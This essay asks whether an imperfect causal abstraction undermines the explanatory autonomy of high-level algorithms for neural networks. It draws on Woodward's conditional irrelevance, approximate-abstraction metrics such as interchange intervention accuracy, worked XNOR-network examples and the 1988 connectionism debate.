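# Does an Imperfect Causal Abstraction Refute the Autonomy of High-Level Explanations of Neural Networks?

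## What do abstraction and autonomy mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody has to understand them for this to work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, therefore look for a simple algorithm that the network carries out and that is shorter than the full list of weights. They often find one that fits on most inputs but fails on some, and to account for the failures they have to go back to the units and weights. Does the algorithm still explain the network's behaviour by itself, or is it a rough summary of an explanation that only the weights can give? Philosophers call this the question of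 autonomy, and they have long asked it about psychology or economics in relation to physics. It is unusually tractable for networks because there is a precise theory of what it takes for an algorithm to fit.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small logic circuit as an example. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2. The circuit therefore outputs 1 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does. Psychologists have used the task of judging whether two pairs are alike in this way for decades, because it requires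 a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not.

We run the model by setting its inputs and working forward until every variable has a value. We intervene on it by overriding one of its rules. For example, if we hold B2 at 1, B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B2 as before. A causal model specifies the effects of such interventions, which a table of inputs and outputs does not. Two circuits can give the same output for every input and still give different outputs once we fix a gate in the middle.

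A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations of its units, and its rules contain the weights. This description is the low-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. They also grant that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But those facts do not provide understanding. A high-level model, meaning a causal model with few variables and usually an algorithm, is meant to provide it, and must be tested so that it does not become a just-so story.

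### What an exact fit requires

The two models have different variables, so comparing them requires an alignment map. The map assigns a group of units to each high-level variable and specifies which activations of the group correspond to each value of the variable. It may leave some units out. Not every grouping is suitable. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) consider a modeller who would like to replace three variables with their sum. If two settings of the variables have the same sum but lead to different outcomes, the sum omits information that affects the outcome, and the modeller should not use it.

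Once there is a map, it can translate complete states of the network into states of the high-level model (call this translation τ), and it can translate interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model (call this ω). The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into a high-level state. On the right side, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. The equation requires both procedures to produce the same high-level state. Other general frameworks have appeared since Beckers and Halpern wrote, but *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still starts from the requirement that interventions at the two levels be consistent. There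 are also graded versions, such as those in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), for models that only mostly or nearly meet this requirement.

Whether an abstraction holds depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. Airing an advertisement makes sense at both levels, but forcing voter number three to vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart. So the abstraction holds only if the permitted interventions are limited to the advertisements.

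Under an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, the modeller chose the translation of states, τ, and the translation of interventions, ω, separately. Beckers and Halpern show that a modeller can abuse this freedom by choosing an ω that hides what most people would regard as important differences between two models. Under their stricter definitions, τ determines ω. They expect the most useful special case to be constructive abstraction, where the low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and the maps for the individual groups determine everything else.

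Researchers who intervene on a network must choose which values to put into it. An arbitrary value might push the network into a state that it never reaches in normal operation, so researchers usually use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of a group of units. Then they run it on another input, the base, while holding that group at the recorded activations. Making the same swap in the high-level model gives a prediction of the network's new output.

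### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues build a thirteen-variable network by hand and show that the XNOR circuit is a constructive abstraction of it. It is small enough to run with a pencil. The four inputs are x1 to x4, there are two hidden layers of four units each (h1 to h4 and k1 to k4), and there is one output, y. Every unit after the inputs applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Written out, the rules are:

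- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

Copies of the paper show the last two weights as 0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99, as the first run below shows. Geiger and colleagues also subtract these terms in the formula they give in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version of the same network.

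The alignment map pairs each input of the network with an input of the circuit. It assigns h1 and h2 to B1, and sets B1 to 1 when the two activations are equal. It assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. It sets C to 1 when y is 0. The map leaves out the second hidden layer.

For the input (1,0,1,0), which has two mismatched pairs, the first hidden layer is (1,0,1,0). In the second hidden layer, k1 and k2 are both 0, because the two pairs differ by the same amount, while k3 and k4 are both 1. The sum inside the output unit is −1.98, so y is 0, which counts as C = 1. The circuit also gives C = 1, because B1 and B2 are both 0 and therefore equal. If the last two weights were positive, y would be 1.98 and the network would give the wrong answer.

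We can now run an interchange intervention with (1,0,1,0) still as the base and (1,1,0,1) as the source. The first pair matches in the source input, so h1 and h2 are both 0. We put those zeros into the base run and leave h3 and h4 at 1 and 0. The second hidden layer becomes (0,1,0,1), the sum inside the output unit is 1 − 0.99, and y is 0.01, which counts as C = 0. In the circuit, the matching swap sets B1 to 1 and leaves B2 at 0. These are unequal, so C is 0. The circuit therefore correctly predicts what the network does under a manipulation that no ordinary input would produce.

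This always works for inputs of 0 and 1 because the later layers receive h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not. The same is true of h3 and h4. The two sums therefore have four possible combinations, and the output y is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they are not. For the larger version, whose inputs are three shapes, each encoded as a pair of numbers, Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction* check by computer all 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps with a single source and 531,441 swaps with two. The algorithm and the network agree in every case.

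Geiger and colleagues report, however, that in a network trained on this task, no grouping of units matched the circuit. The circuit appeared only after they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, so that each high-level variable corresponded to directions spread over many units. They call such a change of coordinates a translation. An alignment map for a trained network will therefore typically do more than sort units into groups.

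Even the hand-built network no longer always matches the circuit if its inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the first pair differs by 0.001 and the second by 1. Both pairs are mismatched, so the circuit's answer is yes. But the sum inside the output unit is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so the network's answer is no. This happens whenever both pairs are mismatched but one difference is less than roughly 1/200 of the other. The circuit is still right for nearly all other inputs, but stating where it goes wrong requires a low-level correction, which is an amendment to the algorithm's predictions that must mention details the algorithm leaves out. Here those details are the sizes of the differences and the weight of 0.99.

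Geiger and colleagues discuss a near miss of this sort. On their account, the network strictly speaking implements a patched circuit with the exception built in, not the simple circuit. Yet they allow that somebody might insist that the simple circuit is more explanatory, perhaps because simpler algorithms tend to be more useful for prediction, or because a larger system around the network treats the exception as an error and corrects it. Whether that person would be right depends on what one wants from a high-level explanation.

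### Autonomy and the pigeon

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) gives the most useful account of autonomy for this purpose, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. We can explain the peck by saying that the target was scarlet or that it was red. Woodward counts both explanations as true, because changing either property can stop the pecking. But the first explanation omits the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target.

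Another candidate explanation lists every shade in the spectrum, with a rule for which shades lead to pecking. It is correct and complete, but someone who already knows whether the target is red learns nothing more about the pecking from the exact shade.

Woodward turns this observation into a definition. Let E be the thing to explain, X the high-level variables and Y the low-level ones. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if some interventions on X change E and some interventions on Y change E, but no intervention on Y that leaves X at its given value changes E. When this holds, an explanation of E in terms of X is autonomous from the details Y.

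Without the clause about interventions on Y, the definition would miss the interesting cases. Exact shades do matter to the pigeon, since changing scarlet to blue stops it from pecking. Activations likewise matter in a neural network. The claim is only that the high-level variables already capture everything the details contribute to E. Whether this holds depends on the choice of E. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at maroon, then, given that the target is red, the shade would be irrelevant to whether it pecks but relevant to how hard. Woodward presents the strict definition as a limiting case, which even the thermodynamic description of a gas only almost satisfies, and then relaxes it.

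This sets a higher bar than the traditional argument for autonomy, which rests on multiple realizability, the fact that different low-level states can amount to the same high-level state. Woodward notes that multiple realizability is not enough. Conditional irrelevance requires that all the low-level variation within a high-level value make no difference, not just that some different low-level states share that value. In the pair-comparing network, with inputs between 0 and 1, countless activations of h1 and h2 count as "different", so that value is multiply realizable. But which of these activations occurs still matters, because when the second pair differs by 1, a first-pair difference of 0.5 leads to the right answer and a difference of 0.001 to the wrong one.

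Laura Franklin-Hall has pressed Woodward on why, if coarser variables are acceptable, an explanation should stop at "red". Suppose that tickling the pigeon or stimulating its brain also makes it peck. Then a single variable for "red target or tickling or stimulation" seems to cover the causes of pecking even better, though it hardly looks like a better explanation. Woodward replies that these are separate variables that can be manipulated separately. A blindfold breaks the connection between red targets and pecking but leaves the effect of tickling intact, and the combined variable cannot represent that. The same reply applies to the circuit. Replacing B1 and B2 with a single table from inputs to answers would lose no predictions about ordinary runs, but the table would not show what happens when a researcher changes the result of one comparison and leaves the other alone.

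### No worse, better, or merely separate

"Autonomy" has at least three uses in this debate, and an imperfect fit matters more for some than for others. The weakest describes how people work. Economists do not consult particle physics, and a researcher can study a network's algorithm without reading its weights. Nearly everyone agrees that limits of time and calculation justify working this way. They would justify it even if the high-level account were only a convenient approximation, so no conclusion about explanation follows from this use.

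Woodward defends a stronger claim. Where conditional irrelevance holds, the high-level explanation of E is no worse than the low-level one, even if someone could produce the low-level one. We may want the high-level explanation because of human limits, but it is as good as the low-level one because of a fact about the world, namely that the remaining details make no difference to E. Conditional irrelevance permits using the coarser variables but doesn't require it, since the complete list of shades explains the pecking just as fully as "red" does.

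Haug (2011), in *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance; or, Why Do the Special Sciences Exist?*, goes beyond parity and argues that some terms of the special sciences (all sciences other than fundamental physics) have greater explanatory relevance to certain things than physical terms do. On Haug's account, this superiority does not depend on human cognitive limits or rest solely on multiple realizability. Someone could accept Woodward's claim and reject Haug's by holding that the list of shades is long-winded but that this is not an explanatory defect.

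A familiar argument for high-level explanation is weaker than usual for neural networks. Woodward stresses the difference between an explanation that exists in principle and one that somebody has exhibited. Richard Feynman helped to create the theory that governs electrons, but said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although the theory presumably implied it. Similarly, nobody has derived stock prices from particle physics. With a network, however, a computer can carry out the low-level calculation for any input and print every step, and on Woodward's account a derivation can count as exhibited even if people cannot follow it. Since a low-level explanation is available, the case for the high-level one has to rest on conditional irrelevance. An imperfect fit most directly threatens the claim that the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one.

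### From exact abstraction to conditional irrelevance

An exact abstraction meets Woodward's strict condition, at least for the interventions it covers. Take two permitted interventions on the network, i and j, which differ in low-level detail but have the same translation, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Applying the equation to each of them gives

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

The two runs of the network therefore end in the same high-level state, including the same output, despite the differences between i and j.

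The pair-comparing network, again with inputs of 0 and 1, is an example. On the base input (1,0,1,0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If we replace these two activations with those from the source input (0,1,0,0), h1 becomes 0 and h2 becomes 1. A different unit is now active, but B1 is still 0, the second hidden layer does not change, and y remains 0. The rest of Woodward's definition also holds. The earlier swap, which set both units to 0, changed B1 and the output, so the high-level variable and the activations beneath it are each relevant when the other is not held fixed.

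The converse does not hold. Suppose a proposed circuit keeps B1 and B2 but makes the last gate an AND, which gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. This circuit is wrong whenever both pairs are mismatched, so it is not an exact abstraction. Yet B1 and B2 still determine what the network does, and also knowing the activations of h1 and h2 would not help predict it. The circuit has the right variables but combines them incorrectly, which a different last gate would fix.

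The exact fit depends on restricting which interventions the map covers. Suppose a researcher sets h1 and h2 both to 1, which no input of the network does, on a base input whose second pair matches. The two activations are equal, so a map that tested for equality would count B1 as 1, and the circuit's answer would be yes. But the network computes y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so its answer is no. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, exclude such cases by leaving the map undefined for any activations of the hidden groups that no input produces. The fit is exact, and the exact activations of h1 and h2 are conditionally irrelevant to the answer, only under this restriction.

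## How is an imperfect fit measured, and what kinds of error does it hide?

An abstraction is exact only if its equation holds for every permitted intervention. In trained networks the equation nearly always fails for some intervention, so researchers report how well an algorithm fits as a number, usually a percentage. Algorithms with the same score can have different kinds of error. For example, two algorithms can both fit at 75% even if one could be fixed by changing a single gate and the other would still be wrong however many gates were changed.

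### The distance between two predictions

Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern developed a basic measure of imperfect fit in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Each side of the equation for exact abstraction gives a high-level state. A function d measures the distance between the two states, which is 0 when they are identical. Researchers choose d to suit their interests. For example, someone who cares about a model's predictions of people's height, but not of their gender, can give errors about gender a weight of 0.

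This yields a distance for one intervention i in one context u. A context is a setting of everything that a model takes from outside, which for a network means its input. The simplest way to get a single figure is to take the worst case:

D(L, H) = max over i and u of d( τ(Run(L_i, u)), Run(H_ω(i), u) ).

If D is at most α, then H is an α-approximate abstraction of L. An exact abstraction is the case where α is 0. (The full definition also allows the contexts of the two models to differ and picks the most favourable translation between them.)

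Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use a climate model by Chalupka and colleagues as their running example. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of points across the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature, and one state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. We can run the low-level model on the detailed winds and then summarise the resulting temperatures, or we can summarise the winds first and use the high-level model to predict the temperature state. The two results are close but not always equal. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern think this is normal for high-level models in science.

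Taking the maximum distance is a harsh standard because one unusual case can determine the result. If the contexts have known probabilities, we can instead average the distance over contexts and take the maximum only over interventions. If only large errors matter, we can count how often the distance reaches some threshold. We can also average over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, we could in principle set a room's mean temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no heater with a fan does this, and it seems unreasonable to fault a theory of room temperature for failing in that case. This averaging requires an estimate of how likely each low-level intervention is, given the high-level one.

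Researchers still disagree about which of these measures to use. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) lists several earlier works that average the error over interventions and one that takes the worst case. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) favours the maximum as a robust evaluation but allows a mean or weighted average in other settings. It also warns that a trivial high-level model that carries no information can have a lower error than a useful one, because it makes almost no predictions that could be wrong. This problem affects all of these measures.

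### Can we separate the error from the abstraction?

Some approximate abstractions can be treated as an exact abstraction plus some error, though not all can. Physicists can think of the ideal gas law in this way. They first assume that particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace the particles' kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction. A neural network would follow the same pattern if some algorithm fit it exactly and the proposed algorithm were a slightly inaccurate version of that one.

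The two steps can be combined in either order. If H fits the network exactly and the predictions of H′ are always within α of those of H, then H′ is an α-approximate abstraction of the network. If instead H exactly fits a second network whose states are always within α of the real network's, then H fits the real network to within kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation magnifies a difference between low-level states.

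Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern show that an approximate abstraction cannot always be separated into an exact abstraction and an approximation of it. Suppose that in a chain of three variables, X2 copies X1 and X3 copies X2. A modeller groups X1 and X3 into one high-level variable, Y1, and uses X2 as the other, Y2. If we set Y1, then X2 follows X1, so Y2 depends on Y1. If we set Y2, then X3 follows X2, so Y1 depends on Y2. Correct rules for Y1 and Y2 would therefore be circular, which the causal models in question do not allow. The modeller's high-level model is a finite distance from the chain, but there is no exact model in the same variables for it to approximate.

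Their proofs also give two conditions under which a corrected high-level model exists, with new rules that fit exactly but the same variables and map. First, the dependencies must not form a cycle. Second, any two permitted interventions with the same translation, in contexts with the same translation, must lead to the same high-level state.

This obstacle does not arise at the low level when the map is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable has its own separate group of units. In that case, we can always describe another network, with the same variables as the real one but different rules, that the algorithm fits exactly, even when no algorithm in the same high-level variables fits the real network.

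### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, put these measures into one general scheme. It has three ingredients: a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S, such as the mean, that condenses the comparisons into one number. The degree of fit is then

S, for i drawn from P, of Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ).

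They illustrate it with addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, so 17 + 15 becomes 10 + 10. The true sum is 32, which rounds down to 30, but the high-level model gives 20. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The error is therefore 4.5 if S is the mean and 10 if S is the maximum.

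Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the special case that most work on neural networks uses. Sim is 1 if the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean:

IIA = E over i drawn from P of 1[ out(τ(Run(L_i))) = out(Run(H_ω(i))) ].

Here "out" picks the output from a high-level state, and the bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. P is usually a distribution over interchange interventions. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy in predicting the network's outputs.

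IIA compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph except where they affect the output. Geiger and colleagues do not regard any single measure as correct. They suggest that safety may demand a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while a rougher one is enough for others.

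### One defective network, several scores

A small change to the pair-comparing network shows how much depends on these choices. Its inputs are again 0 or 1. We add one unit to the first hidden layer,

h5 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

which is 1 if the first pair is (1,1) and 0 otherwise. The next layer now uses h1 + h2 + h5 wherever it used h1 + h2:

- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h5 − h3 − h4)
- k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2 − h5)
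- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h5)

The rules for k4 and y are unchanged. The activations (h1, h2, h5) are (0,0,0) for the pair (0,0), (0,0,1) for (1,1), (1,0,0) for (1,0) and (0,1,0) for (0,1), so the hidden layer distinguishes the two matching pairs, (0,0) and (1,1). But later layers receive only the sum of these activations, which is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for the other three pairs, so they treat (1,1) as a mismatch.

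The high-level model is still the XNOR circuit. The map assigns h1, h2 and h5 to the variable B1. It translates both (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) to B1 = 1 ("same") because both come from matching pairs.

Suppose the base input is (1,0,0,0). If the source's first pair is (0,0), we copy (0,0,0) into the base run. Every unit in the second hidden layer is then 0, y is 0, and the network's answer is yes. The circuit's answer is also yes, since B1 and B2 are both 1. If the source's first pair is (1,1), we copy (0,0,1) instead. Now k1 and k3 are 1, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network's answer is no. But the circuit's answer is still yes, because both swaps set B1 to 1 and B2 is unchanged.

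Swapping these three units overwrites everything the base's first pair contributes, so the network and the circuit disagree exactly when the source's first pair is (1,1). If all inputs are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time, and the IIA for B1 is 75%. If instead the first pair is (0,0) in 49% of inputs, (1,1) in 1% and mismatched in 50%, the IIA is 99%, although the network's weights are unchanged.

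| Measure | All inputs equally likely | (1,1) in 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IIA for B1 | 75% | 99% |
| Largest error of any single swap | 1 | 1 |
| Largest error for any setting of B1, averaged over the ways of producing it | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| IIA for B1 after discarding inputs that the network gets wrong | 100% | 100% |

The second row counts an error as 1 if the two high-level states differ and 0 if they don't. The worst case is total failure in both columns because the maximum doesn't depend on how often a swap occurs. A network that answers at random would therefore get the same score. The third row uses the averaging from the thermostat example. Half of the matching pairs are (1,1) in the first column and one in fifty in the second, so setting B1 to 1 produces errors at those rates.

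The last row reflects a common and reasonable practice. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) test an interpretation only on inputs that the network handles correctly, so that the network's mistakes are not blamed on the interpretation. Here the network gives the wrong answer on every input that begins with (1,1), so this filter removes all the failures. The circuit then gets a perfect score even though it does not describe how the network handles a quarter of its possible inputs.

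The score also does not show where the fault is. If we swap h3 and h4 to test the second pair's variable, the IIA is again 75% with uniform inputs, even though nothing is wrong with those units. The swaps fail because the base's first pair is sometimes (1,1).

### How certain is a score?

For thirteen or fourteen units we can work out the IIA exactly. For a large network researchers can only try a sample of swaps, so the score they publish is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as one and supplies the missing error bars. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate lies within

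√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value. At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

Many researchers watch the results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough, which the fixed-sample formula doesn't allow for. Asiaee's simplest remedy is a wider margin that remains valid however often someone looks. After 5,000 swaps, this margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 under the fixed-sample formula. A more elaborate method adapts to how much the results vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments. One experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept only the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. The adaptive method took 64 runs to certify that the two agreed at least 90% of the time, and the wider margin took 1,141.

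That result, an estimated agreement of 99%, was for mild interventions, which swapped each retained unit with a probability of 0.1. When Asiaee raised the probability to 0.5, agreement for the same simplified network fell to 69%. As with the defective equality network, changing the distribution of interventions changed the score for the same pair of models.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If (1,1) makes up 1% of inputs, somebody who tries 100 random swaps on the defective network has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and with 300 swaps the chance is still about 5%. Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate on swaps they suspect will fail and then reweight the results so that the final score still refers to the original distribution. The method can estimate IIA precisely, but Asiaee says it does not establish whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

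### Three faults with the same score

In each of the following three cases, B1 has an IIA of 75% with uniform inputs. The cases differ in what it would take to correct the high-level model.

The defective network is a case of merged states, in which the map gives two network states the same high-level value although they have different effects. This violates what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, whenever two low-level states have the same translation, the states they bring about must also have the same translation. Adding HDL and LDL cholesterol together as "total cholesterol" violates it because HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so raising the total could lower or raise the rate.

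Merged states need a low-level correction. The two swaps with the base (1,0,0,0) had the same translation and the same context but different results, so by the condition that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proved, no rewriting of the circuit's rules can produce an exact fit. One might try to avoid the low level by adding a rule that reverses the answer if A1 and A2 are both 1. This works on ordinary runs. It does not work for the swaps, where A1 and A2 keep the base's values of 1 and 0 while h5 comes from the source. As long as the variables and the map stay as they are, the correction has to mention h5. (Whether to keep the map is a separate question.)

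Xia and Bareinboim propose handling merged states with a projected abstraction, which divides a low-level variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it treats as random. In their example, an insurance claim has a 90% chance of approval under one cheap plan and 10% under another, and an analyst wants to refer only to "cheap" plans. The projected model keeps "cheap" and draws the particular plan at random, in the proportions in which each company offers it. One company offers the 90% plan four times as often as the 10% plan, so its cheap plans lead to approval 74% of the time. The other company has the opposite ratio, which gives 26%. In the full model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan, but in the projected model it also affects approval directly, because knowing the company still helps predict which cheap plan a customer has.

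We could do the same for the defective network by adding a random term that makes the circuit treat a "same" as a "different" half of the time, or 2% of the time with the skewed inputs. The circuit would then give the right frequencies without mentioning h5. But the term's probability still comes from a low-level detail and is correct for only one mix of inputs. To predict whether a particular run will go wrong, we would still have to look at h5.

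A wrong rule is a much less serious fault. The circuit from the last section whose final gate is an AND has one. It disagrees with the original, sound network when the source's first pair and the base's second pair are both mismatched. This happens with probability ½ × ½, so the IIA is 75% again. But a researcher can state the correction, replacing the gate, using only the circuit's vocabulary, even if the low-level model helps them discover it.

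In the remaining case, influence bypasses the units on the map. Suppose we add a side unit to the sound network, leave it off the map, and have it reverse the final answer whenever x1 and x2 are both 1. On ordinary inputs this network behaves exactly like the defective one, since both go wrong when the first pair is (1,1). The IIA for B1 is also the same, but the failures now depend on the base. A swap replaces h1 and h2 but doesn't change the side unit, so the network and the circuit disagree when the base's first pair is (1,1), regardless of the source.

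The bypass in this example doesn't need a low-level correction, because the circuit already includes A1 and A2 as variables, and an extra arrow from them to C can represent the reversal. It would need one if the network's inputs were shades of grey, the circuit recorded them only as "light" or "dark", and the side unit responded to the exact shade. No high-level variable would then carry the information that the bypass carries, so a correct prediction would require the shade or the side unit's activation.

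Researchers can tell these faults apart by looking at individual swaps. Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each node is an input and an edge joins two inputs if swaps in both directions give the results the algorithm predicts. They then search for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have an edge. In one experiment, they tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, retrieves an item from a list of ten groups by keeping track of the group's position. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs had an edge, but the algorithm did well when the question concerned one of the first three groups or the last, and badly when it concerned a group in between.

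A high IIA within such a group can be weak evidence for a variable. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for a variable that records which language people speak in a given city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking cities. If we swap one Spanish-speaking city for another, the answer should still be Spanish, so a part of the network that had nothing to do with language would also pass the test.

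In their most instructive case, they trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, further to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R". They aligned a single variable, the final answer, with a site partway through the network, and got an IIA of about 78%. In most of the well-behaved group of inputs, "P and Q" was false. The answer then depends on R alone, which suggests that the site carries only R.

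This reading fits the score well. If the site carried exactly R, and P, Q and R were each true half the time, random swaps would succeed 81% of the time. The other 19% would split evenly between two faults. In half of the failures, the source's answer is yes only because P and Q are true, so the swap carries "R is false" into a base run where the answer is yes only if R is true. This fault is a case of merged states, because "yes" covers two states of the site that have different effects. In the other half, P and Q are true in the base, and their influence bypasses the site, so the network's answer remains yes whatever the researcher puts there.

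## What is the argument that an imperfect fit refutes autonomy?

When an algorithm's errors come from merged states, no new rule for its variables will remove them, and exact predictions have to mention the network's units. It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm never explained anything by itself. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. An explanation is autonomous only if, given its variables, lower-level detail makes no difference to what it explains.
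2. Where a high-level model fits a network imperfectly, lower-level detail does make a difference, given the model's variables.
3. So correct predictions require low-level corrections.
4. So the explanation is not autonomous.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its first premise requires Woodward's strict conditional irrelevance, although Woodward himself does not. The rest comes from a 1988 dispute about an earlier generation of neural networks.

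The conclusion follows from the first two lines alone. The third matters because it describes what researchers find in practice. If no rule in the high-level variables predicts every output correctly, then at least two states of the network must agree on those variables but lead to different outputs, so conditional irrelevance fails.

### The argument at full strength

That an algorithm is sometimes wrong would not be very damaging by itself. What makes the argument forceful is that the low-level account explains the algorithm's successes as well as its failures. Take the pair-comparing network with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, and let a and b be the sizes of the differences within the first and second pair. The network's rules then reduce to

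y = ReLU( |a − b| − 0.99·(a + b) ),

and its answer is yes when y is 0. If one difference is 0 and the other is not, the sum in the brackets is positive and the answer is no, as the XNOR circuit predicts. If neither is 0, the sum is positive only when the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger. For inputs drawn evenly from the whole range, that happens about once in 150 times. So one formula accounts for the 149 cases where the circuit is right and for the one where it is wrong. Somebody who has the formula might well regard the circuit as just a name for the region where the two agree.

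Another argument starts from Woodward's view that the depth of an explanation depends partly on how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. Critics have objected that fundamental physics would then always give deeper explanations than the special sciences. Woodward's requirement that somebody exhibit the answers protects economics from this objection, but it doesn't protect the circuit, because the formula above exhibits the answers, including those to questions the circuit gets wrong.

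The argument does not threaten every higher level, either. Smolensky (1988) points out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that if we can describe one level exactly, we can ignore all the levels below it when predicting behaviour. Rounding aside, the rules for a network's units are exact, so we can ignore the transistors. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore agree that the low-level model is autonomous from electronics and deny only that the algorithm is autonomous from the low-level model. Woodward's own view of levels even seems to support the argument. He takes talk of levels to be just a way of expressing local claims about conditional independence, so if the independence fails, it is hard to see what else the higher level could consist in.

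### The dispute over connectionism

Connectionism, which became popular in the 1980s, models the mind with networks of simple units instead of programs that manipulate symbols. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that mental states must have parts that combine, much as the words of a sentence do. They argued that a network would be a poor model of the mind if it lacked this structure and would merely implement a symbolic program if it had it. In the second case, its units would matter to psychology about as much as a computer's wiring matters to someone studying its software.

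Smolensky rejected this because an implementation guarantees that the higher-level description is exactly right, and he hypothesized that symbolic descriptions of intuitive thought are not. Only a description at the level of the units, whose activations stand for features finer than our everyday concepts, would be complete, formal and precise. He compared the symbolic account to classical mechanics and the unit-level account to quantum mechanics. He allowed that a symbolic account could describe some conscious rule-following, such as a novice's use of a textbook formula, with reasonable precision.

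For example, a network that Smolensky built with Riley answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some of its units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others each represent a combination of changes that the laws of electricity allow. No unit contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The units adjust to one another hundreds of times before they settle, and groups of these adjustments amount to decisions that come in nearly the same order as the steps of a symbolic program.

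The network provably gets the right answer if the question is well posed and it has unlimited time, as if the laws were written inside it. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and may violate Ohm's law in doing so. If it has too little time, it may settle on a wrong answer. Smolensky explains these results with one function that scores how well each state of the network satisfies the constraints. The states that obey every law score highest, and the network searches for them. The laws describe only where an ideal search ends, but the function also describes searches that end in other states.

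So Smolensky accepted something very close to the claim that correct predictions require low-level corrections, but did not conclude that symbolic explanations should be abandoned. He held that lower-level theories usually enrich higher-level ones and explain their successes and failures without replacing them. Under his Principle of Approximate Explanation, if a low-level theory implies that the high-level laws hold approximately in a certain range of circumstances, we may use those laws to give approximate explanations of what happens in that range.

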